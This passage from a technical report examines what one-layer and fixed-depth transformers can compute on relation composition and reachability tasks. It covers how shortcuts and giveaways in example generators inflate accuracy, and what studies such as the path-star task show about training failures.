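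But a round is a relation composition, which one small layer of standard attention can't do. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) solves this by adding blank tokens. Each extra token handles a triple (i, k, j). It looks up whether i reaches k and k reaches j, and in a later layer the token for (i, j) checks whether any of its triples found both. This takes 8,000 extra tokens for a graph with 20 nodes. The same method solves ordinary relation composition in a fixed number of layers, so the one-layer impossibility result gives no reason to expect a deeper model with extra tokens to fail.

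Models with one token per node don't need the extra tokens, because they compare whole rows of the table. This is how the simplified transformer of Ye and colleagues triples the distance it covers with each layer.

A fixed number of layers probably isn't enough for graphs of every size. The usual argument compares transformers with circuits. *TC⁰* is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of gates, where each gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that fixed-depth transformers can't solve any problem outside TC⁰ if their numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length.

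Relation composition is well inside TC⁰, since one layer of AND gates followed by a layer of OR gates computes it. Reachability is probably outside TC⁰. The undirected version belongs to *L*, the class of problems a program can solve while remembering only a few positions in the input. The directed version belongs to *NL*, which also allows the program to guess. To check whether airport 5 is reachable from airport 1, for example, the program can guess one flight after another, remembering only the current airport and the number of flights so far.

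Undirected reachability is as hard as any problem in L, and directed reachability is as hard as any problem in NL. If TC⁰ contained either problem, it would equal the corresponding class. Most researchers think both equalities are very unlikely, but nobody has disproved either. As of August 2026, it was still open whether TC⁰ circuits could solve every problem in NEXP, a much larger class. Fixed-depth transformers therefore can't solve undirected reachability on graphs of every size unless TC⁰ equals L, or directed reachability unless TC⁰ equals NL.

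The many proofs that AI systems produced in late 2026 didn't settle this. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) mentions OpenAI's proof that L equals BPL, and that RL equals both. This means that programs with logarithmic memory gain no extra power from random choices, but it leaves the relation between TC⁰ and L open. A proof of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about circuits that add and multiply numbers, came in November. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough, because TC⁰, L and NL all lie inside P.

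The depth a transformer needs also depends on its width. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues showed that logarithmic depth is sufficient for connectivity, and that narrow transformers need it if a conjecture from parallel computing is true. The conjecture is that a group of computers, each with limited memory, can't quickly distinguish one long cycle from two cycles half as long. Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers*, found that constant depth is enough for many graph problems if the width grows in proportion to the number of nodes. In the extreme case, one token is wide enough to hold the entire graph. Attention can then copy the graph into that token, but the small network that follows still has to find the path.

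### Cost estimates that relied on refuted assumptions

Some claims about how much time attention needs depend on another assumption, the *strong exponential time hypothesis* (SETH), which is roughly that no algorithm for a family of logic puzzles is much faster than trying every solution. Alman and Song (2023) used it in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* to argue that no algorithm can compute standard attention in much less than n² time when the scores are large.

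In October 2026 OpenAI published a faster algorithm for these puzzles, which refutes both SETH and a weaker hypothesis. But as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out, results derived from the two hypotheses may still be true. The n² estimate has lost its support, but the new algorithm does not provide a faster way to compute attention.

Match3 has a similar history. Without the modulus, it closely resembles 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that sum to zero. Researchers long assumed that no algorithm could solve 3SUM in much less than n² steps. Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted this with an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps.

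Neither refutation affects the impossibility results for one layer. The VC argument counts patterns and relies on no assumption about how hard a problem is, and the running time of Strassen attention comes from an explicit algorithm.

### What the bounds mean for eight elements

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but the experiments of Kozachinskiy and colleagues used small inputs. For three of the four tasks, their models had one head and an embedding dimension of 16, so each half of the input could affect the answer through 17 numbers. The inputs require at least the following splitting VC dimensions:

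| Task | Input size | Splitting VC dimension, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Function composition | 25 to 30 values | 24 to 29 |
| Relation composition | 6 to 8 elements | 5 to 7 |
| Coloured paths | 6 to 8 elements | 2 to 3 |

For relation composition and coloured paths, the requirement is below 17, so there is no sign of a bottleneck. For function composition it is above 17, but this doesn't prove the model must fail. The limit from Goldberg and Jerrum's theorem also rises with the number of operations, and a calculation with 17 parameters can have a VC dimension well above 17. The fourth task, Match3, used a modulus of 37 with 30 to 35 numbers, but the proof needs a modulus of roughly 60 for sequences of that length.

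The inputs used in the impossibility proof for relation composition are easy to solve with only eight elements. Ana's and Eva's lists then have seven entries each, so a head with 16 coordinates can reserve one for each of the 14 entries, give all tokens equal weight, and pass every entry to the output network. That network needs only seven comparisons to find a match. But this handles only a single pair. To fill in the whole table, the same weights would have to let each of the 64 tokens pick out its own row and column, and the theorem doesn't establish whether 16 coordinates are enough for that.

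The lower accuracy of standard attention in these experiments agrees with the theorem but doesn't follow from it. The cause could also be training, or a width that is too small for reasons the proof doesn't capture. One way to investigate is to train the same one-layer model with a larger embedding. If it then succeeds on tables of the same size, having only one layer was not the obstacle.

The positive results need similar care. The Strassen construction for relation composition multiplies its scores by n⁴, which is about 17 million for a table with eight elements. Training starts from small random weights, and AdamW, the training method in these experiments, normally shrinks them a little at every step. A trained model that succeeds may therefore have learned a quite different solution from the one in the proof, possibly one that works only on the kinds of tables it has seen.

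## Generating examples and finding giveaways in them

The program that generates the examples determines which shortcuts will work. A typical generator samples inputs at random, computes each label with an exact algorithm, makes yes and no about equally common, removes duplicates, and splits the remaining examples into a training set and a test set. Before training, the experimenter should measure how well trivial predictors do on these examples. A *trivial predictor* is a rule that ignores something the correct answer depends on, such as always answering yes or counting co-authors. A *giveaway* is a feature of the examples that lets such a rule beat guessing.

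Kozachinskiy and colleagues published pseudocode for the generators of their four tasks, and each generator is short enough to check by hand. The baseline scores given here for these tasks were calculated from that pseudocode for this report and are not results from the paper.

### Sampling, balancing and splitting

For relation composition, the generator picks a number of elements from 6 to 8, sets each table entry to 1 with probability 0.325, and computes every label by trying each middle element. It does this 50,000 times. A random 90 percent of the examples are for training, and the rest are for evaluation.

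The density of 0.325 is meant to balance the labels. With seven elements and a density of 0.1, only about 8 percent of the answers would be yes, and a model that always outputs no would get 92 percent of them right. At a density of 0.6, about 95 percent would be yes. At 0.325, the share is 50 percent for six elements, 55 percent for seven and 59 percent for eight, so the size of the table weakly predicts the answer. The position of the queried pair in the table also helps predict it. For a pair (i, i), a single 1 at R_ii is enough for a yes, and 65 percent of these answers are yes, compared with 53 percent for other pairs.

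Removing repeats matters most when there are few possible inputs. Only 2^9 = 512 tables have three elements, so a test set of such tables would contain hardly anything new. With six elements there are about 69 billion tables, and 50,000 random samples will seldom contain the same one twice.

Single questions repeat far more often than whole tables. In a table with seven elements, the answer for two different elements i and j depends on the 13 entries in row i and column j, which have only 8,192 possible patterns. The training set contains about 15,000 tables of this size, each with 42 such questions, for a total of roughly 630,000. Nearly every question in the test set therefore matches one from training, though usually at a different place in the table. No network could store the answers to all possible tables, but storing 8,192 patterns is much more plausible.

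### A zero that gives away the answer

In the function composition task, the model reads the values f(0) through f(n − 1), with n between 25 and 30, and must decide whether f(f(0)) = 0. The answer is yes for only about 7 percent of random sequences, so the generator chooses the label with a fair coin and edits the sequence if its answer doesn't match. It changes a no to a yes by overwriting the value at position f(0) with 0, and a yes to a no by changing f(0) to a position whose value isn't 0.

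As a result, every positive example contains a 0, while many negative examples contain none. For n = 27 the shares are:

| Zeros in the sequence | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37% |
| One | 39% | 37% |
| Two or more | 61% | 25% |

Answering yes whenever a 0 appears anywhere gets all the positives and 37 percent of the negatives right, or about 69 percent overall. This rule can be applied without looking up f(0) or composing anything, so a score of 69 percent on this task shows only that a model can detect a 0.

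Building the examples in pairs easily removes this giveaway. For example, a positive sequence might have f(0) = 3, f(3) = 0 and f(5) = 8. Swapping the values at positions 3 and 5 makes f(3) = 8, so the answer becomes no, but the sequence still contains the same numbers. Any rule that ignores their order will score 50 percent on a set of such pairs. Both members of a pair should go on the same side of the train-test split, or the test set will contain near-copies of training examples.

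### Counting ones instead of searching

The giveaway in relation composition comes from the task itself, not from an intervention by the generator. Suppose there are seven airports, with a flights leaving i and b flights arriving at j. There are C(7, b) ways to choose which airports the b flights come from, and C(7 − a, b) of them avoid all a airports that i flies to. If row i and column j are independent, the chance of a yes is

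1 − C(7 − a, b) / C(7, b).

| Departures from i / arrivals at j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 29% | 43% | 57% |
| 2 | 29% | 52% | 71% | 86% |
| 3 | 43% | 71% | 89% | 97% |
| 4 | 57% | 86% | 97% | 100% |

With four departures and four arrivals, the answer is always yes because two sets of four airports chosen from seven must overlap. With no departures or no arrivals, the answer is always no.

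The best rule that uses only the two counts is to multiply them and answer yes if the product is at least 4. At a density of 0.325, this rule gets about 77 percent of the answers right, compared with about 54 percent for always answering yes. A one-layer transformer that scores 80 percent on these tables therefore does only slightly better than a rule that never checks whether any airport is on both lists.

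These figures treat row i and column j as independent, but both contain the entry R_ij, and when i = j that entry alone can determine the answer. Without this approximation, the share of yes answers rises only from 54.2 to 54.7 percent.

Balancing the labels can't remove this giveaway, since the overall shares of yes and no are already close. Larger tables weaken it. With 100 elements and a density of 0.083, half the answers would be yes, and guessing from the counts would be right a little over 60 percent of the time. The experimenter can also keep the same data and score the model separately on pairs with two departures and two arrivals. Counts barely help on these pairs, because 11 of the 21 possible arrangements give a yes. A table with seven elements contains about five such pairs, so the 5,000 evaluation examples include thousands of them.

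### Labels that depend on missing information

The pseudocode for coloured-path queries leaves the colours out of the saved input. If someone followed it literally, two examples could have identical inputs and opposite labels.

In the version used for the experiments, the answer for i and j is yes if they have flights to two different airports in the same city. Suppose the generator randomly assigns each of seven airports to one of seven cities. If i flies only to airport 3 and j flies only to airport 4, the answer depends on whether 3 and 4 are in the same city, which the table doesn't show. The best guess is no, which is right six times out of seven, and no architecture or amount of training can improve on that.

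For other pairs the best guess is yes. A predictor that always picks the more common answer across all possible colourings scores about 74 percent on tables with seven elements, which is the highest average accuracy any model could reach without the colours. A model that scores well above this on new examples must therefore have received the colours somehow. Kozachinskiy and colleagues describe the accuracy of Strassen attention as high on all four tasks, so the program they ran probably did supply the colours. Checking their code could confirm this.

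The labels are also less balanced than intended. Kozachinskiy and colleagues set the density to 0.433 to get equal shares of yes and no labels, but the pseudocode gives 56 percent yes for six elements, 62 percent for seven and 68 percent for eight. A model that always answered yes would score about 63 percent.

Even the worked example for this task contains a mistake. It shows a table with seven elements, their colours and the resulting answers, but the printed answers repeat the original table without its diagonal, and 20 of the 42 are wrong. Swapping i and j can't change the answer in this version of the task, yet the example has yes for (0, 1) and no for (1, 0), so the mistake is visible without any calculation. It may be confined to the printed page, since the accompanying text explains one of the answers correctly. Still, it shows why it is worth recomputing some labels with a second,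 separately written program and checking symmetries that the task must obey.

### Shuffled copies in the test set

The Match3 generator produces at most 5,000 original sequences. To reach 50,000, it repeatedly picks a sequence it already has, shuffles it, and adds the shuffled version with its labels rearranged to match. The random split into training and evaluation data comes afterwards.

Whether a number in the sequence gets a yes depends only on which numbers the sequence contains, so shuffling the sequence doesn't change the answer for any number. If the program follows the pseudocode, about 99 percent of the evaluation sequences have at least one shuffled copy in the training set. A model could answer these correctly without adding anything up if it recognised the collection of numbers and had memorised which of them got a yes. It isn't known whether any of the trained models did this.

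Searching for exact duplicates would not catch these copies, because the order of the numbers differs. Sorting each sequence before comparing them would fix this. It is simpler to split the 5,000 originals first, then make the shuffled copies separately on each side of the split. The same problem can arise with graphs, where renumbering the nodes or listing the edges in a different order produces a new input with essentially the same content.

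Balancing creates a second giveaway in Match3. The modulus is 37, so if a sequence contains at least 19 different numbers, every answer is yes, for the same reason that two sets of four airports must overlap among seven. A uniformly random sequence of 30 numbers contains about 21 different ones, so the generator has to repeat numbers to get sequences with many no answers. In the example that Kozachinskiy and colleagues print, the first eleven numbers include six 9s. All the 9s get a no and the other numbers get a yes, so the rule "no for the number that repeats, yes for the rest" would be right for all eleven. One example can't show how common this pattern is, but it would take only a few lines of code to find out.

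### Why random graphs make poor reachability tests

Random graphs are the obvious source of examples for reachability, but the distances between their nodes are short, and the number of edges at a node strongly predicts what the node can reach.

Distances are short because the number of nodes within reach multiplies with every step. If each node has about ten neighbours, six steps reach roughly a million nodes. Removing edges doesn't do much to produce long distances. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) measured distances in random graphs with 128 nodes while varying the number of edges. Paths were short when the graph had many edges, and most nodes were isolated when it had few.

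Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found the same problem in a related task, in which a model has to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal. They measure difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of steps a search must take before the right direction is clear. This can be much less than the length of the path. If every wrong branch ends after two steps, the branch that continues must be the right one, even if the goal is ten steps away. In their simplest generator, each node has between one and four incoming edges from randomly chosen earlier nodes. Of 10 million graphs with 41 nodes, most had a lookahead of 1 or 2 and values above 6 almost never occurred, so average accuracy on such graphs is a very poor measure of how well a model handles long searches.

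The number of edges at a node, its *degree*, is informative because a node with no edges can't be connected to anything. Ye and colleagues trained models on 20-node graphs in which any two nodes had an edge with probability 0.08, and the models picked up a degree shortcut. A node in such a graph has 1.5 neighbours on average, and about one node in five has none.

Examples can still contain giveaways after their labels and distances are balanced. Abbe and colleagues generated directed graphs with 24 nodes and 24 edges and trained a transformer to decide whether a path led from one node to another. In half the examples the two nodes were unconnected. In the other half, their distance was 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The transformer reached about 80 percent accuracy, but a rule that checks only the edges at those two nodes scores about 82 percent. It answers no if the first node has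 no outgoing edges or the second has no incoming ones, and yes otherwise.

The rule is never wrong about connected pairs, because a path needs an edge out of its first node and an edge into its last. A score of 82 percent therefore means that it also identifies about 64 percent of the unconnected pairs. The trained model scored similarly, with perfect accuracy on connected pairs and about 60 percent on the others. Abbe and colleagues also compared individual answers, which is more informative than comparing scores. When the model answered no, one of the two degrees was almost always zero. On graphs made of cycles, where no degree is zero, it answered yes every time and so scored 50 percent, even when the connecting path had only two steps.

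### Cycles and other constructed graphs

Abbe and colleagues designed the *cycle task* to remove such hints. In half the examples, the graph consists of two separate cycles of n nodes, with one of the queried nodes in each. In the other half, it is a single cycle of 2n nodes, and the queried nodes are n steps apart, so the distance between them grows with the graph, unlike in random graphs. In both cases, every node has degree 2 and the graph has 2n edges.

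For n = 3, the graph is either two triangles or one hexagon. Looking at two of the six edges doesn't help tell which it is, because 6 of the 15 possible pairs touch in both graphs. A difference appears only with three edges, because 2 of the 20 possible sets of three form a triangle in the two-triangle graph and none do in the hexagon.

For every n, any n − 1 edges likewise look alike in both kinds of graph. Abbe and colleagues express this through the *globality degree* of a task, the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, carry a usable amount of information about the label. Usable information shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n as the input length n grows. The cycle task with cycles of length n has a globality degree of at least n, while random graphs have a low one because a few edges near the queried nodes help. Abbe and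 colleagues conjecture that ordinary transformers can efficiently learn to beat chance only if the globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that training fails on a variant with one or three cycles.

Removing every hint makes a task harder to learn, because partial hints also help a network improve early in training. A model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the cycle task for n = 7 within 100,000 training steps, each with 512 fresh graphs. When the training data mixed all sizes from 2 to 7, the model began to beat chance on the largest size within 30,000 steps.

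The cycle task also has its own giveaway. The answer is always yes when the graph has one cycle and no when it has two, so a model can ignore the two queried nodes and just count the cycles. Adding two-cycle graphs in which both queried nodes lie in the same cycle would force the model to use the queried nodes, although the path between them would be shorter than n. Perfect accuracy would be good evidence that a model can follow long chains, but no evidence that it can search, because each node in a directed cycle has only one outgoing edge and the model never has to choose between branches.

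Saparov and colleagues built a generator for graphs that do require choices. It works in these steps:

1. Choose a lookahead L and create a chain of L edges from the start to the goal.
2. Add one or more other branches at the start, each with at least L edges, so that no wrong turn ends early.
3. Add a chain of random length, possibly zero, that leads into the start.
4. Add extra nodes with up to three incoming and three outgoing edges, and attach them preferentially to nodes that already have many.
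5. Renumber all the nodes at random.

Steps 3 to 5 exist only to remove giveaways. After step 2, the start has no incoming edges and every other node has exactly one. A model could therefore find the path by working backwards from the goal, since there is only one edge to follow at each step. The extra nodes break this pattern, and the renumbering keeps node names from revealing when the generator created them. Because L is a parameter, the experimenter can make every lookahead equally common.

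A graph can then contain several correct next steps. Saparov and colleagues pick one at random as the label during training, but accept any of them in evaluation. Unlike with the missing colours, the model has all the information it needs to give an acceptable answer. To avoid overlap between training and test data, they generate the test examples first and discard any training example that exactly matches one of them. As with Match3, exact matching wouldn't detect a renumbered copy.

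### Predictors to try before training

The best score achieved by a trivial rule is a fairer baseline for a trained model than 50 percent. To find it, the experimenter can start with rules that use only one feature, such as the number of ones in the input. Even a feature that seems irrelevant can be useful. In SimpleLogic, a collection of artificial logic puzzles, the number of rules in a puzzle helps predict the answer. A small decision tree trained on many features of this kind can also find combinations that nobody thought of.

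Testing a predictor with one part of the input removed can reveal giveaways. If it scores as well without the question as with it, the question isn't adding the information it should. For a part that should matter, such as the colours, the score without it also shows how much accuracy is possible without using that part.

| Predictor | What a good score reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the most common answer | Unbalanced labels | Coloured paths: 63% |
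| Read only the size of the input or the place of the question | Labels that vary with size or position | Relation composition: 65% yes on the diagonal, 53% elsewhere |
| Check which values occur, ignoring their order | Traces of how the generator made positive examples | Function composition: 69% |
| Count the ones in the row and column | Counts that can replace a search | Relation composition: 77% |
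| Check whether either node has degree zero | Degrees that can replace a path | Reachability in random graphs: 82% |
| Ignore the question | Labels that depend only on the rest of the input | Cycle task: 100% |
| Hide one part of the input | How far a model can get without that part | Coloured paths without colours: 74% |
| Copy the answers of the most similar training example | Near-copies on both sides of the split | Match3: about 99% of evaluation sequences have a shuffled copy |

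## Training the model and scoring it on the distribution it was trained on

Kozachinskiy and colleagues used their 50,000 examples per task to compare standard, triangular, third-order and Strassen attention in one-layer models. They trained each model eight times on 45,000 of the examples, scored it on the other 5,000 and reported the median accuracy. Each run had a different *random seed*, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

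Strassen attention reached high accuracy on all four tasks and did significantly better than standard attention on each. For comparison, a trivial counting rule scores 77 percent on relation composition, and a trivial rule that checks for a 0 scores 69 percent on function composition.

With 5,000 evaluation examples, chance has little effect on such comparisons. A rule that is right 69 percent of the time on function composition would nearly always score between 67.7 and 70.3 percent, so a model that scores 72 percent must be using more than that rule. Relation composition has about 250,000 evaluation labels, but labels within a table depend on many of the same entries, so they carry less information than 250,000 independent questions.

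### What an accuracy figure averages over

Function composition has one label per example, so per-label and exact-match accuracy are the same. In relation composition, a table with seven elements has 49 labels. If a model gets 99 percent of labels right and its errors are independent, it gets every label right in 0.99^49, or about 61 percent, of these tables.

| Per-label accuracy | 6 elements (36 labels) | 7 elements (49 labels) | 8 elements (64 labels) |
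|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 70% | 61% | 53% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 95% | 94% |

Errors are rarely independent, though. A per-label accuracy of 99 percent means 49 errors per 100 tables of this size, which leaves 51 tables fully correct if each error falls in a different table and 99 if they all fall in the same one. The same per-label accuracy can therefore come from a model that is slightly unreliable everywhere or from one that fails completely on a rare kind of table.

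Exact-match accuracy exposes shortcuts better than per-label accuracy does. Counting gets 77 percent of the labels right, but it would almost never fill in a whole table correctly. However, exact match hides partial progress, so a model that has improved from 60 to 90 percent per label still appears to have learned almost nothing. It is therefore useful to report both.

The method of averaging also affects the reported accuracy when tables differ in size. Suppose a model gets all 36 labels right in one table and 32 of 64 in another. The average of the two tables' accuracies is 75 percent, but only 68 percent of all labels are correct. Training software often averages over batches, which can cause a similar distortion. With a batch size of 64, 5,000 examples make 78 full batches and a last one of only eight. If every batch counts equally, each example in the last batch has eight times the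 weight of an example in a full batch.

Reporting only the median of several runs can mislead. With eight runs, the median is the average of the fourth and fifth best scores. If five runs reach 99 percent and three get stuck at 55, the median is 99 percent, and a reader can't tell from it that three runs failed. If one more run gets stuck, the median drops to 77 percent. No run scored near that, but a reader could easily take it for the score of a model that had learned to count. Plotting all eight scores avoids both problems.

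### What a high score does and doesn't establish

A high score on relation composition shows that the model isn't recalling whole tables. There are 2^49 possible relations on seven elements, and even after accounting for some densities being more common than others, the chance that any seven-element evaluation table also occurs in the training set is about 1 in 80,000. The model could still have stored the patterns of single rows and columns. On Match3 it could have stored whole collections of numbers, because most of these probably occur in both the training and evaluation sets.

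A high score also excludes every rule that would have scored lower, such as counting. Experimenters who score many trivial rules in advance can therefore exclude more of them.

Evaluating on the training distribution is also a reasonable way to compare architectures. They all see the same examples and could use the same surface patterns, so a difference between their scores must come from the models or from how well the training settings suit them. On a different distribution, a low score alone wouldn't show whether an architecture had failed to learn the task or had learned it in a way that didn't transfer.

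But equal conditions are hard to arrange. At a width of 16, each weight matrix in a head has 256 entries. The formula for standard attention uses three such matrices, triangular attention uses four, and third-order and Strassen attention use five. A standard head would need a width of about 21 to have as many weights as a Strassen head of width 16. The amount of computation per training step also differs. For a table with eight elements, standard attention computes 4,096 scores per head and third-order attention computes 262,144. Whether to equalise width, weights or computing time depends on the question, and a careful comparison would try more than one.

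The score can't distinguish between rules that give the same answers on the evaluation examples. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 5,000 examples. Its true error rate on that distribution is probably below 0.06 percent, or about one example in 1,700. The model could fail on every input of a kind rarer than this without affecting its score.

For example, seven airports could form a single chain, with one flight from each to the next and no others. At the density used for training, only about one table in 3.7 million has this form, so the 50,000 examples almost certainly contain none. A person can easily do the task on a chain, but a perfect score on the evaluation set would be no evidence that the model can. More examples from the same generator would hardly help, since it would take millions to find even one chain.

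An advantage on one task may also disappear on a slightly longer version of it. Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Poly-Attention*, show that Strassen and third-order attention can compose two functions but not three. They propose *tree attention*, which can compose any fixed number. For two functions, it uses the Strassen score without the last of its three dot products:

f_i · g_j + g_j · h_k.

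This is enough because the steps form a chain. The model has to match the question to the right entry of the first function, and that entry to the right entry of the second, but it never needs to compare the question with the last entry. Leaving out this comparison also saves time, because the sum over k then depends only on j. The model can compute it once for each j and reuse it for every i, which takes about n² steps in total, as with standard attention. So Strassen attention isn't necessarily the best choice for composition in general, even though it did best against standard attention on the four tasks.

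### When the training objective causes the failure

A low score is also ambiguous, because it may result from limited expressivity or from a failure to learn. The clearest example of a failure to learn is the *path-star task*. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed it in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* to be as easy as possible while still requiring a model to look ahead.

The graph has a start node with several separate paths of equal length leading out of it. The model reads the edges in random order, along with the start node and a goal node at the end of one path. It must write out the path from start to goal. Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 5 and the two paths are 7–3–9–4 and 7–8–2–5. The only difficult decision is whether to go to 3 or 8 first. A simple way to decide is to work backwards from the goal. Only 2 leads to 5, only 8 leads to 2, and 8 is next to the start.

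For each experiment, Bachmann and Nagarajan used 200,000 graphs of one shape, with node numbers drawn from 0 to 99. Training and test graphs came from the same distribution, so a failure couldn't be due to unfamiliar graph sizes. They tested a small transformer trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent architecture that doesn't use attention. Except on graphs with 20 paths, where some models scored zero, all three did about as well as someone who picks a path at random. These are the exact-match accuracies for GPT-2 Large, with two changed versions of the training alongside:

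| Graph | Picking a path at random | Standard training | Earlier nodes hidden | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Standard training uses *teacher forcing*, in which the model learns to predict each node from the correct earlier nodes of the path, even if it would have predicted different ones. To predict 2 in the example, it is given 7 and 8, so it only has to find the edge that leaves 8 and can ignore the goal. The same lookup works for every node after the first choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary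 cues.

They tested for the cheat directly by giving trained models a randomly chosen first node. On graphs with up to ten paths, GPT-2 Large followed that path to its end more than 99 percent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Per-label accuracy would have been high despite this failure. On a graph with two paths of 20 nodes, a model that guesses the first step and looks up the rest gets 97.5 percent of the nodes right under teacher forcing, though only half of its paths are correct.

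Once the model uses the cheat, it can learn to work backwards only from the label for the first choice, which gives very little guidance. If any step of the backward search is wrong, the answer is usually wrong too, so getting most steps right doesn't lower the loss. With ten possible operations for each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations to try. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that the search would be much easier for a model already inclined to repeat one operation at every step. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) makes the related argument that once a model has perfected the cheat, finding the right path is at least as hard as learning parity, which is the task of deciding whether a list of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Parity is hard to learn because changing any single entry changes the answer.

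Bachmann and Nagarajan tested whether the first choice would be easy to learn if the cheat didn't pull the weights into a bad region. They trained GPT-2 Large to output only the first node after the start, and it still scored at chance, with 50.2 percent for two paths and 18.9 percent for five. The first node is therefore hard to learn on its own, and training on the other nodes could have helped if the cheat hadn't made them so easy to predict.

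Two changes to training restore that help. In the first, a meaningless symbol replaces every earlier node of the path, so the model has to work out each node from the graph alone. It then learned the nodes closest to the goal first, as expected if it was working backwards. In the second, the model writes the path from goal to start, so each step has only one possible continuation. GPT-2 Large went from 19 to 99 percent on graphs with five paths without any change to its architecture, so the architecture hadn't been holding it back. But hiding the nodes doesn't always work. The small transformer succeeded with it only on the simplest graph, and most of the models that failed couldn't fit even their training data.

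### Making the task learnable without abandoning next-token prediction

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggested that next-token prediction might be a poor way to learn planning more generally, such as when writing stories. Later work narrows this claim. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, proved that transformers can express a solution to the task and found settings in which an encoder-only model, where every token can receive information from every other, learned it consistently.

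GPT-2 is a decoder-only model, in which information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, asked whether such models could also learn the task under teacher forcing. He trained small ones with eight layers on 100 million fresh examples each. With the standard procedure, none of 40 runs succeeded, even though the smallest graphs had only nine nodes. Several modest changes made the task learnable. For paths of seven nodes, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* gives these numbers of runs out of five that exceeded 95 percent exact-match accuracy:

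| Training | 2 paths | 3 paths | 4 paths | 5 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edges of each path listed in order | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Some earlier nodes hidden at random | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Extra loss for ranking all remaining nodes | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Listing the edges in order helps because a decoder-only model can only pass information forward. With random order, it has to handle an edge differently depending on whether the next edge on its path is listed before or after it. Ordering doesn't reveal the answer, since the edges of different paths are still mixed together, so the architecture accounts for part of the difficulty.

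Frydenlund attributes the other improvements to *subtask decomposition*, meaning that training includes shorter versions of the same problem. In the path 7–8–2–5, choosing 8 requires two steps back from the goal. If training hides the 8 when the model has to predict 2, the model can't look up the edge from 8. It has to take one step back from the goal instead, which is the first of the two steps needed to choose 8. The ranking loss has a similar effect because it makes the model predict all the remaining nodes of the path, in order, at every step.

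If this is right, the model should be able to learn the task even when the cheat remains available, as long as it also trains on easier versions. Frydenlund confirmed this by mixing graphs with different path lengths. Choosing the goal from anywhere along a path, not only its end, also worked. *The Belief State Transformer* had reported that this second method failed, but when Frydenlund repeated it with settings close to the original ones, 3 of 20 runs succeeded. At that rate, four runs would have a roughly even chance of all failing.

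Another of his experiments suggests that planning may not be the hard part. The models first had to list the first and last nodes of every path as pairs, sorted by one of the nodes. They found and sorted the right nodes but usually couldn't match each first node to its last node. The models learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. Matching the two ends of a path requires following edges but not choosing between alternatives, so the models were failing at something more basic than planning.

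The two sides still describe the cause differently. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective, because a simple change to it lets a transformer learn the solution. Frydenlund argues that next-token prediction is sufficient if the data include subtasks. Both explanations fit the experiments, since changing either the objective or the data can fix the problem. The failure comes from using this objective on data with this structure, so it is weak evidence about next-token prediction on ordinary text.

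It isn't clear how far the remedies extend. With five paths of 12 nodes, all five runs with the ranking loss beat chance, but none reached 95 percent. Frydenlund also can't explain why subtasks are necessary. He advises against using path-star to judge new architectures, because small details of the setup have a large effect on whether a model learns it.

The Clever Hans cheat can't explain standard attention's low scores in the Strassen experiments, because the model there fills in every answer in one pass and never receives the correct answers to other questions as input. But those experiments used only one training procedure for each task. On path-star, 40 failed runs looked just as conclusive until someone changed the order of the edges, so a different training procedure might also change the Strassen results.

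## Testing again on the same problems sampled differently

Testing a model on examples from a second generator can tell apart rules that score equally well on the first, because the second generator makes other kinds of examples common. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) ran such a test on BERT, then one of the most widely used transformer language models.

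### A logic task with a known solution

Zhang and colleagues built *SimpleLogic*, a set of puzzles about Alice. One puzzle might state two facts, "Alice is kind" and "Alice is calm", and two rules, "if kind and calm, then patient" and "if patient, then popular". The model must decide whether a given adjective follows from the facts and rules. In this puzzle, "popular" follows in two steps. If the facts and rules don't prove an adjective, its label is "false".

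Each puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, with at most four times as many rules as adjectives and one to three conditions per rule. Solving it takes at most six steps. For a false query, the number of steps is how deep a search must go to rule out every proof.

The labelling algorithm is *forward chaining*. It starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions all hold, and repeats until it derives no new facts. If every rule had a single condition, the algorithm would compute reachability in a directed graph, with adjectives as nodes and rules as edges.

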